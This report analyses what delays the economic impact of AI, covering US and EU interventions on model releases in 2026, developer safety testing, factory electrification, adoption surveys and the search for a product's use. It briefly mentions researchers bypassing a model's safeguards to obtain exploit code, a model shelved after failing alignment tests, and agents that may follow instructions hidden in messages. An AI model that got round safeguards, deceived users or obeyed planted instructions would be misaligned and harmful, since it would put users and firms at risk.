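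Developers have had trouble finding out what the government expects of them. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration finalized the framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the government has repeatedly intervened in particular companies' plans without clear rules, which has left the industry very uncertain.

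The European Union has stronger powers but also lets developers release general-purpose models without prior approval. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

Older European rules had already delayed some launches. Google opened its chatbot Bard to American and British users in March 2023 but not to EU users until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information. That year Italy's regulator also kept ChatGPT out of the country for about four weeks.

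### Two American interventions in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days after the release, the US government banned all foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

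The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1.

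Users lost access to the models for 19 days. Building the filter took some of that time, and Anthropic might not have built it on its own, since it considered the bypass minor. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warns that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic still wants officials to have the power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

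Next, on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, because the government had asked it to. Officials approved access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). They cleared a broad launch twelve days later, on July 8.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. This reading is reasonable, although two cases in one month do not show how the government will treat later models. The government did not delay the first use of either model. Fable 5 was already on sale when the order came, and OpenAI's partners had GPT-5.6 from the first day.

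### Testing by the developers

AI companies also delay their own products. Before a release, they look for dangerous abilities, check how easily users can get past the safeguards, and run alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what its developers intend. They then fix what they can. In the month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards.

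Testing can also end without a release. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited roughly a month longer for an upgrade. That month the company wrote that its stricter safety requirements were slowing releases.

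No regulator ordered this delay, so a forecaster should count it separately from regulation, probably as engineering, since a model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions is also a worse product. Some of the work now has a government deadline, however. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place a month later. The promises are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish. The audits would add a new stage only if auditors could hold up a launch rather than report after it.

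### Medical devices and driverless cars

Regulators in medicine and transport mostly look at what a product is for, whether or not it contains AI. In the United States, software sold to diagnose a disease usually needs medical approval, but a general chatbot does not.

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the result. It examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. The company behind it started in 2010 and tested the system on 900 patients at ten clinics in 2017. The FDA decided about three months after receiving the application. As with drugs, developing the system and collecting evidence took most of the time.

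Later products have often had an easier route. By 2025 the FDA had authorized more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, most of them after the maker showed that the device was similar to one already on the market. Updates are a bigger problem for AI, because a device maker may need new clearance for a significant change, whereas a chatbot company can change its model any day. The FDA now lets makers get a plan for future changes approved in advance, which reduces the repeated waiting.

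Some states require permits for driverless taxis, sometimes separately for each area. Arizona required little, and Waymo opened its driverless service to the public there in October 2020. California requires permits from two agencies, one for the vehicles and one for carrying paying passengers. Waymo applied for the last permit it needed to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in December 2022 and received it in August 2023, after the agency had postponed its vote twice. That was almost three years after the Arizona opening, but the final application accounts for only eight months of the gap, and San Francisco's streets are harder to drive.

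Waymo has to repeat the permit stage whenever it expands, although the stage can get shorter. Its next California application, for Los Angeles, took about six weeks in early 2024. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which helps, but the company still needs permits. Regulators can also withdraw a permit. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service the following year.

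### Whether regulation will slow AI by years

Some critics expect government vetting to hold back AI in general. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis company RANE, warns that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the conservative think tank AEI, cites Europe, where it blames regulation for delayed products and lower investment.

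The American record of 2026 so far is much milder:

| Model | What happened | Delay | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Withdrawn June 12, restored July 1 | 19 days | US government |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited release June 26, cleared for broad launch July 8 | 12 days | US government |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, with a later model released in November | About a month | OpenAI |

Customers also had substitutes while they waited, including Anthropic's own older models. Uncertainty about the rules has not visibly deterred investors, since spending on data centers kept rising through the summer.

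Even a regular delay for every model would have a limited effect, because developers can train the next model while officials examine the last one. The public would always be a fixed time behind. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, a delay of *d* months leaves users with models that handle tasks

*2^(−d/3.6)*

times as long as they otherwise would. A 30-day wait makes the tasks about a sixth shorter. A ten-month wait, the FDA's usual target for reviewing a new drug, would make them about a seventh as long. That would matter a great deal in any given month, but it would still delay the arrival of a particular ability by only ten months.

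The calculation assumes that regulation does not affect the pace of research, but some proposed laws would. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress in December 2026. Under the MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let officials test models before companies use them, even internally, and limit how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit could delay transformative AI by years, because it would apply to research as well as finished products.

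None of these bills is close to becoming law. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee during the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and members will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so mid-2028 at the earliest, though the government would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately.

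A reasonable starting assumption is that regulation and safety testing will delay general-purpose AI software by only weeks over the next year or two, but a serious accident or a change of policy could make delays much longer. A British rule held back gas power for 15 years, even though officials could have waived it for any station. An American limit on AI would probably not last as long if developers abroad kept going, much as Japan and France bought gas plants while Britain did not.

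## Complementary assets and the reorganization of work

Customers can try a new AI model the day it goes on sale. Getting much out of it takes longer, because a firm has to connect it to its own data and software, decide who is responsible for its mistakes, and often change how people work. American factories needed about forty years to make the same kind of change with electric motors. Firms seem to be adopting AI faster than that, but most still report little effect on output or jobs.

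### What has to surround an invention

In a 1986 paper, the economist David Teece argued that inventors often lose out to imitators because an invention earns money only in combination with complementary assets, such as manufacturing, distribution and after-sales service, and a rival may have better ones. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, gives the example of the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI began selling in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing to run such a complicated machine, and established medical equipment suppliers could provide these better than EMI. EMI lost its lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth.

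Teece sorts complementary assets by how closely they are tied to the invention:

- Generic assets need no tailoring. A maker of running shoes can use mostly general-purpose equipment, apart from the molds for the soles.
- Specialized assets involve dependence in one direction. Container shipping relies heavily on trucks, but truckers can cheaply switch from containers to other loads.
- Cospecialized assets and the invention depend on each other. Mazda's rotary engine needed special repair shops, and the shops needed the engine.

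Teece distinguished generic from specialized assets to explain who profits from an innovation, but the distinction also helps explain delays. Generic assets usually exist already, while companies have to build the specialized ones. They hesitate to do so before they know which design will become standard, since they may not be able to use the equipment for anything else.

The phones and office computers that let AI spread so quickly are generic assets. A hospital that wants AI to help with diagnosis also needs specialized ones, including links to its patient records, staff who know when to overrule the system, and a procedure for the cases it gets wrong. Models change every few months, so cautious firms may have reason to wait before building around any of them.

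Sometimes the missing asset has not been invented yet, as with optical fiber in Rosenberg's example of the laser. The electric motor depended on several inventions that did not exist yet.

### The electric motor in the factory

Thomas Edison began selling electricity in 1882, and a factory probably used it to drive machinery the next year, but electricity did little for productivity until the 1920s. In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), the economic historian Paul David examines why. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) describes what was happening inside the factories during that time.

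In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows alongside them. All the shafts turned whenever the engine ran, even when workers were using only a few machines. By various estimates, the shafts took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

Early adopters mostly replaced the engine with one or a few large motors and kept the shafts, belts and machine layout. In textile mills a single motor might drive more than a thousand looms. The shafts wasted as much power as before. Some owners then gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so this cut total costs by less than 1 percent.

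The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Without shafts overhead, owners could arrange machines in the order that work moved through the factory. They could also use cranes to lift heavy pieces, let in more light, and add machines without stopping the others. David points out that they could build single-story factories. Earlier factories had several floors to keep the shafts short, and the buildings had to be strong enough to carry the shafts.

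In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These figures came from enthusiasts, but the national statistics eventually moved the same way:

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for factory machinery | Output per hour of labor (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
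|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5 percent | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25 percent | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53 percent | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78 percent | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors went from almost nothing to more than half of factory power, yet output per hour rose only 28 percent. In the 1920s, when unit drive became common, it rose 72 percent. Electricity probably does not account for all of that gain, because assembly lines and other new methods were spreading at the same time. But many of those methods depended on being able to put a machine anywhere, which unit drive allowed.

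Several things slowed the adoption of unit drive. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their products for individual motors. The cheapest and simplest motors, which ran on alternating current, could not easily change speed. Many small firms could not afford a generator and had to wait until utilities offered them power. Steam turbines made that power cheaper, but they became the main type of engine in power stations only around 1917.

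David's main explanation, quoted in *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT*, is that it was unprofitable to replace factories that still worked. Owners tended to wait until they needed a new building. One shoe factory in Maine was still turning its shafts with electric motors in 1962.

A firm that adopts AI can skip some of this. It buys access to a model over the internet, so it needs no generator or new building. But it may still have software, contracts and job descriptions that work well enough to keep.

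### The productivity J-curve

Reorganizing work costs money, and official statistics mostly don't count what that money buys. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) shows how this can make a useful technology look like a failure for years.

Economists usually measure productivity growth as whatever is left after they account for extra capital and labor:

*p = y − a·k − (1 − a)·n*

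Here *y* is the growth in output, *k* the growth in capital, *n* the growth in labor, *a* the share of income that goes to capital, and *p* the growth in productivity.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of output a year. For two years, the firm has ten of them redesign its work around a new technology. Annual output falls to $9 million while capital and labor stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The ten employees are also producing a better way of working, which costs the firm about $2 million in lost output over the two years, but statisticians do not count this work as output.

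In the third year all 100 go back to their usual jobs and output reaches $11.5 million, so measured productivity is 15 percent above where it started. This overstates the improvement, because part of the extra output is the return on a $2 million asset that nobody recorded. If the asset has to earn $400,000 a year to cover its cost, the true gain is about 11 percent. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

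Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock market values to estimate the hidden assets. If investors value a firm at more than its recorded assets, the difference may include processes and skills that its accounts leave out. In the version published in 2021, they calculate that counting such assets for computer hardware and software would put American productivity 15.9 percent above the official figure at the end of 2017. The effect of AI was still small then.

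The method cannot fully separate hidden assets from other reasons for a high share price, such as market power or excessive optimism. During the dip, a technology that will later raise productivity looks the same in the productivity figures as one that never will. Weak productivity growth in the first few years is therefore poor evidence of whether AI will eventually raise productivity.

### How many firms use AI

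The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 percent said they had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10 percent did (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use in any business function instead, and the figure jumped to about 18 percent. Because the question changed, the two series are not comparable, and a graph that joins them shows a false surge.

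On the newer question, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If that pace continues, half of firms will be using AI by late 2029. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees use AI.

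Firms have predicted their own adoption of AI fairly well. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23 percent expected to be using it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and slightly more were using it by October.

Other surveys give much higher figures, but they measure different things, as Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026*. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*.

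| Source | What counts as adoption | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, from Kent Applied | A US firm used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | October 2026 | 24.6 percent |
| Ramp, from Benaich | A business in the payment company's sample paid for an AI product that month | September 2026 | 55.9 percent |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives say their firm uses AI | Published February 2026 | 69 percent |
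| McKinsey, from Benaich | Respondents say their organization regularly uses AI in at least one function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90 percent |

The Census figure is the best guide to American firms as a whole, because most firms are small and the other samples lean toward larger or more digital ones. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organizations with revenue above $1 billion. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents a similar figure as more than half of all businesses, but its data appear to come from Ramp.

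Counting firms understates how many workers AI affects. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18 percent of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32 percent of workers. Some employees also use AI at firms that have not formally adopted it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of people used generative AI for work in November 2025.

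Most of this use is still shallow. In the Census data, 57 percent of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks, not to take tasks over. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

### Effects on output, jobs and pay

AI can raise output in a single task. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them solve about 15 percent more problems per hour, with the largest gains among newer staff.

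Effects on whole firms are much harder to find. Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not changed productivity or employment at their firm in the past three years. Over the next three years, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. In the Census survey covering November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 percent of firms reported no change in their total employment due to AI, 2.3 percent reported an increase, and 2.0 percent reported a decrease.

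Chatbots have had little effect on pay either, at least in the early data. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official pay records. They found no measurable effect on earnings or hours through 2024, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time.

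Software shows why a large gain in one task can shrink on the way to the finished product. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more software releases. If coding takes a share *s* of the work and becomes *k* times as fast, total output rises by a factor of

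*1 / (1 − s + s/k)*

With *k* equal to eight, output rises by 30 percent if coding is about 26 percent of the work. That share is plausible, since earlier studies found that developers spend between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding. Making coding instant would then raise the gain only from 30 to 36 percent, because developers would still have to decide what to build, test it, and take responsibility for it. The calculation measures progress in lines of code, some of which may be padding, so it may overstate how much the agents speed up coding.

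Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, also doubt that AI caused the layoffs companies have blamed on it. New York asks companies to state on layoff notices whether automation or AI is a cause. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said it was, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. But Narayanan and Kapoor report a Federal Reserve estimate that, since ChatGPT's release, employment of software engineers has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly than it otherwise would have. Employers seem to be hiring less rather than laying people off.

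Most of these results describe 2025 or earlier. The agents on sale at the end of 2026 can do much longer tasks, so the figures may be too low. Depth of use may also matter, as it did with motors. In the Census data, firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in it were more likely to report job cuts, while workers' use of AI for individual tasks made no clear difference.

### What gets in the way

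*The Deployment Wall (2026)* notes that any firm can now buy the same leading models. If some firms get much more out of them than others, differences between the firms probably explain why. The paper also cites older research in which most failed adoptions went wrong after the decision to adopt, when people had to put the technology to use.

Charities and similar organizations described this stage in interviews for *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations (2025)*. They struggled to hire AI engineers, and their approval procedures moved far more slowly than AI itself. Many kept running pilots that seldom became permanent. These organizations are poorer than most companies, but large companies face versions of the same problems:

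- Data: records sit in separate systems, and privacy rules or contracts may forbid a firm to share them with an AI company. Much of what employees know is not written down at all.
- Security: an agent that can read a company's email and files can also leak them, or follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in a message.
- Responsibility: if an AI system gives a customer bad advice, the firm is usually liable, so somebody has to approve the work.
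- Old systems: American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious cost of not modernizing it.

### "AI as normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) makes the general case for slow change. It distinguishes methods, such as large language models, from products, which are applications people can buy, and from adoption, which is people and organizations changing what they do. Methods can improve very quickly. Products take longer because they have to be reliable, and adoption takes longest because it depends on habits, organizations and laws. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, as electricity's did, even if methods keep improving fast.

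Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think adoption is slowest where mistakes do serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used modern ones such as transformers. Newer methods can also fail in unexpected ways. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a signal that comes too late to warn the doctor.

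A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users access to reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of them used one on any given day. It also argues that a better model would not remove the obstacles to diffusion, because most of them lie outside the model.

Critics reply that earlier technologies could not help with their own adoption. A motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI agent can write the code that connects two systems. It can also operate old software as an employee does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing, so a firm may not have to replace that software. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* gives the fullest version of this argument, in which very capable systems might adapt to each organization, learn on the job and solve their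 own deployment problems, while competition pushes firms to let them.

*Grounded Scaling (2026)* accepts that institutions adopt technology slowly but predicts a sharp acceleration once software can automatically check agents' work. It says that a smooth rise in agents' success, with no jump, would count against this prediction. *Position (2026)* argues instead that better AI only moves the limits on adoption. As AI does more tasks, a firm loses more by keeping rigid goals or giving the tools to only some of its staff.

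### How the two views fit the evidence

The comparison with electricity suggests that AI is spreading faster, but it doesn't suggest that AI has changed much yet. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that Americans used generative AI for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of their working hours in 2024, four years after OpenAI began selling GPT-3. Motors supplied under 5 percent of factory power in 1899, sixteen years after a factory first used one. The comparison is rough because one figure is a share of hours and the other a share of power. After 1899, motors took another twenty years to supply half of factory power and about thirty to bring large gains.

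An agent that uses old software exactly as a clerk does resembles the single motor that replaced a steam engine and left the shafts in place. But the savings can be much larger, because power was a tiny part of a factory's expenses and wages are often an office's largest. Suppose wages are 60 percent of a firm's costs and agents take over a third of the work at a tenth of the price. The firm's total costs then fall by 18 percent, even if it reorganizes nothing. This favors the critics, provided the agents are reliable enough to work without constant checking.

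The software figures support Narayanan and Kapoor, because agents have sped up coding far more than they have sped up releases. In 2025 OpenAI was also sending its own engineers to customers such as John Deere to fit its models into their work, which suggests the models could not manage alone. Models have improved a great deal since then, but *Harder Than the Task (2026)* argues that doing a task and working within an organization are separate abilities, so progress on the first need not bring progress on the second. Within an organization, an agent also has to deal with colleagues who have different information, authority and goals.

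The obstacles differ in how much of the work an agent could take on:

| Obstacle | What an agent could do | What people would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Old systems | Operate them through the screen, or write the code that links them to new ones | Approve changes to systems the business depends on |
| Scattered data | Find, clean and combine records | Grant access and settle privacy questions |
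| Unwritten knowledge | Read past messages and ask employees questions | Spend time teaching it |
| Security | Search for weaknesses | Limit what the agent can reach |
| Responsibility | Check its own work and keep records | Accept liability or insure against it |

The middle column contains most of the technical labor. A computer can often check the results of this work, and agents have improved fastest at work of that kind. The last column consists mainly of decisions, which a firm under pressure from competitors could make in months, so forty years looks too long for ordinary office work. Nobody has yet measured how long firms actually take.

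A lag of decades is more plausible in hospitals, courts and other places where errors do serious harm, although the evidence is mixed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan recalls that Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Forecasters now expect the number of radiologists to grow for decades. But courts and insurers may have kept their old statistical methods partly because newer ones predict individual behavior only slightly better and so offer little gain.

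Part of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would come from laws and professional norms they recommend to keep people accountable for what AI does. They describe their view as both a prediction and a prescription, and governments could choose not to follow it. They acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

New firms may matter more than the reorganization of old ones. Utilities found it easier to sell unit drive to companies building a new factory, since those companies had no shafts to scrap. *How Organizations Use AI (2026)* cites research by Kim and Koning showing that startups built around AI are smaller than comparable firms, have fewer layers of management and employ a larger share of engineers. If such firms can undercut established ones, AI could spread without most old firms reorganizing. This would happen more slowly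 in banking or medicine, where a new company needs licenses and customers' trust before it can compete.

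## Finding out what an invention is for

AI startups still have to work out what people will pay for, as most inventors have had to. This part of market creation, called demand discovery, can be slow because makers often guess the wrong use and buyers rarely ask for something they have never seen. Chatbots seem to shorten this stage, since anyone can test a new use by typing a request. Uses whose value takes a long time to show could still need years of trial.

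### Why makers guess wrong

Rosenberg argues that even after a device works, people do not know how far it will improve, what else it needs or what they could do with it. Schumpeter, by contrast, thought that the first sale settled the big uncertainties and left rivals with the easy job of imitating. In cases like the laser, Rosenberg prefers the term "ignorance" to "uncertainty", because nobody could put even rough odds on the possibilities.

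People often see a new technology as an addition to an old one. Alexander Graham Bell titled his 1876 telephone patent "Improvements in Telegraphy". Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to carry private messages for shipping companies, newspapers and navies, mostly where nobody could string a wire. David Sarnoff, who later led the radio company RCA, wanted to send music and news into every household, and that use prevailed after the First World War.

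Inventors tend to be solving a narrow problem. The steam engine began as a pump for flooded mines, and for a long time people thought of it only as a pump. Howard Aiken, who built early computers to solve equations, said as late as 1956 that it would be an amazing coincidence if the same machine could also do a department store's billing.

Some famous misjudgments were fair assessments of the product at the time. Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, saw almost no market for computers in the late 1940s. The ENIAC, an early electronic computer, had 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a room more than 100 feet long. Rosenberg thinks Watson may have been right about machines like that, and wrong only because he didn't expect them to become small, cheap and reliable.

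A slow start can therefore mean that nobody has found the right use, or that the product is not yet good or cheap enough for that use. Letting more people experiment helps find a use but does little to improve the product or lower its price.

### The phonograph, the laser and the accelerometer

Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877 and listed ten uses for it in a magazine article the next year. Music came fourth, after dictation, talking books for the blind, and lessons in public speaking.

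Edison's first phonograph recorded on tinfoil, which wore out after a few plays. Showmen toured with it for a while, and Edison turned to the electric light. Chichester Bell and Charles Tainter developed a better machine with a wax cylinder in the mid-1880s, and Edison brought out an improved phonograph in 1888. Until then the device was too crude for most of the ten uses Edison had proposed, so knowing the best one would have helped only by persuading somebody to improve the machine sooner.

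In 1888 the North American Phonograph Company began leasing machines to offices for dictation, with poor results. In November 1889 Louis Glass, who managed its San Francisco affiliate, put a coin-operated phonograph in a saloon and charged a nickel to hear a recording. Other affiliates soon copied him. The industry had found a use that made money less than two years after the launch of a decent machine. North American still went bankrupt in 1894, and the legal aftermath kept Edison from selling phonographs in the United States until 1896. Confusion about the use therefore delayed commercial success by about two years, or eight if it caused the company's failure.

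Mass sales came much later. Bayus and colleagues date the start of the American market for phonograph records to 1897 and find that sales stayed low until 1918. Average annual sales in that period were only 1.9 percent of sales in the eventual peak year. People already knew that the phonograph was for music, so the 22 years of low sales reflect other obstacles, such as price, sound quality and the patents that a few large companies held.

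The laser had no obvious use when Theodore Maiman built the first one in May 1960. His assistant, Irnee D'Haenens, joked that it was a solution looking for a problem. Rosenberg explains that the laser had no clear predecessor, so it could not just replace something people already bought. Small uses came quickly, and doctors in New York treated a patient's eye with a laser in December 1961. Supermarket scanners followed in 1974 and compact discs in the early 1980s.

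The lawyers at Bell Laboratories who saw no link between lasers and telephones probably delayed the company very little. Its researchers already had communications in mind, and they sent a telephone call along a laser beam in December 1960. They lacked a good way to carry the light. Ordinary glass fiber then lost 99 percent of it within about 20 meters. In 1970 Corning made fiber in which light traveled a kilometer before losing that much, and AT&T began field trials in the mid-1970s. The first transatlantic fiber-optic cable opened in 1988 and could carry 40,000 conversations at once, compared with 138 for the best cable of 1966. Nearly all of the 28 years from the first laser to that cable were spent on engineering and complementary assets.

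The accelerometer chip, which senses changes in speed, is a better example of time lost to not knowing the use. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Unleash the Unexpected for Radical Innovation* describes how a scientist at the chip maker Analog Devices began experimenting with tiny mechanical devices on circuits in the early 1980s, expecting to sell them to car makers. After the team showed that it could make them economically, the company spent ten years looking for applications in cars. The main one, in the early 1990s, was detecting crashes to trigger airbags. The company was presumably also improving the chip during the search, so at most ten years were lost to not knowing the use. Today the same kind of chip rotates the picture on a phone when its owner tilts it, but that use required phones with large screens, which came later.

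### How new firms can bring on a takeoff

If makers cannot guess the best use, more makers might help, because they will guess differently. *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* explains sudden rises in sales similarly, although it puts more weight on quality. New firms improve on the primitive first versions and often tailor their own to particular groups of customers. Buyers think better of the product, more of them want it at any given price, and sales take off. Variety should also reveal what people want, since a firm that sells a version for one group soon learns whether those customers exist.

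Agarwal and Bayus tested this on their 30 products with a proportional hazards model, which estimates the chance that a product takes off in a given year if it has not done so already. In its standard form, the model is

*h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁ × entry + β₂ × price)*

where *h(t)* is that chance *t* years after the first sale, *h₀(t)* is the chance when both factors are zero, and *β₁* and *β₂* measure how strongly firm entry and price affect it. Entry explained the timing of takeoff better than any other factor they tested, including falling prices. In a few markets, such as turbojet engines, sales rose even as prices went up, according to MIT Sloan Management Review.

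In figures that Bayus and colleagues published later, the 15 markets with the highest entry rates took off after a mean of seven years, and the other 15 after 21 years. Part of this gap comes from how the entry rate is calculated. It is the share of firms that are new each year, averaged over the slow period. Every firm is new in a market's first year, so a short slow period tends to produce a high average. The hazard model largely avoids this problem because it compares products of the same age.

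The test cannot show why the firms entered. They may have seen demand coming, in which case entry would predict the takeoff without causing it. Bayus and colleagues also found that more firms entered markets where the stock of patents was growing quickly, so better technology may have attracted both the firms and the buyers. The test supports the idea that price alone rarely starts a mass market, but it is weaker evidence that firms find new uses by trial and error.

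### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in June 2020 without choosing a use for it. It offered a general "text in, text out" interface for almost any task in English and invited users to help explore the model's strengths and limits (OpenAI, 2020). The interface was an API, which lets programmers send requests from their own software, and at first only approved customers could use it. The companies that tried it before launch included a legal research firm and the makers of a study app and a companion chatbot, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*. By September 2020, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access, according to its announcement of a license for Microsoft.

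This let many firms try many versions, and they found some good uses. Companies sold tools for writing advertisements, and GitHub sold a coding assistant built on a relative of GPT-3. But the mass market came from ChatGPT, OpenAI's own general-purpose chatbot, released on November 30, 2022, as a research preview. Its makers saw it as a more polished version of two-year-old technology. Some staff bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a press account that Willison (2023) quotes. It had a million users within five days.

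Three things had changed since 2020: how OpenAI trained the model, how people reached it and what they paid.

GPT-3 was trained only to continue a text. To get an answer, a user often had to write several examples of questions and answers and leave the last answer blank. OpenAI then trained models to follow instructions, so people could simply ask. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, described this change in an interview summarized in TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. OpenAI made the instruction-following models the default in its API in January 2022.

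Ten more months passed before ChatGPT, during which a model that could take plain requests was on sale but was used mostly by programmers. ChatGPT put a similar model on a simple web page and let users correct it or ask for more in conversation. It was also free. The earlier model cost only about one cent for a 500-token answer by late 2022, so the price probably mattered less than having to set up a paid account for something of unknown value.

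Nobody has tested the three changes separately, but later evidence suggests that the interface matters a great deal. Anthropic (2026) compared people using its Claude models in a chat window or its office assistant, Cowork, with people using Claude Code, an agent for programming. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Users gave Claude Code more freedom even when the underlying model was the same.

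| Invention and use | Time lost to not knowing the use | Time when something else held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Phonograph, for recorded music | About 2 years, 8 at most | About 11 years before 1888, and most of the time from 1896 to 1918 |
| Laser, for long-distance telephone calls | Almost none | 28 years, to the first transatlantic cable |
| Accelerometer chip, for cars | Up to 10 years | Some of the same 10 years |
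| GPT-3, as a public chatbot | Up to 10 months | About 19 months |

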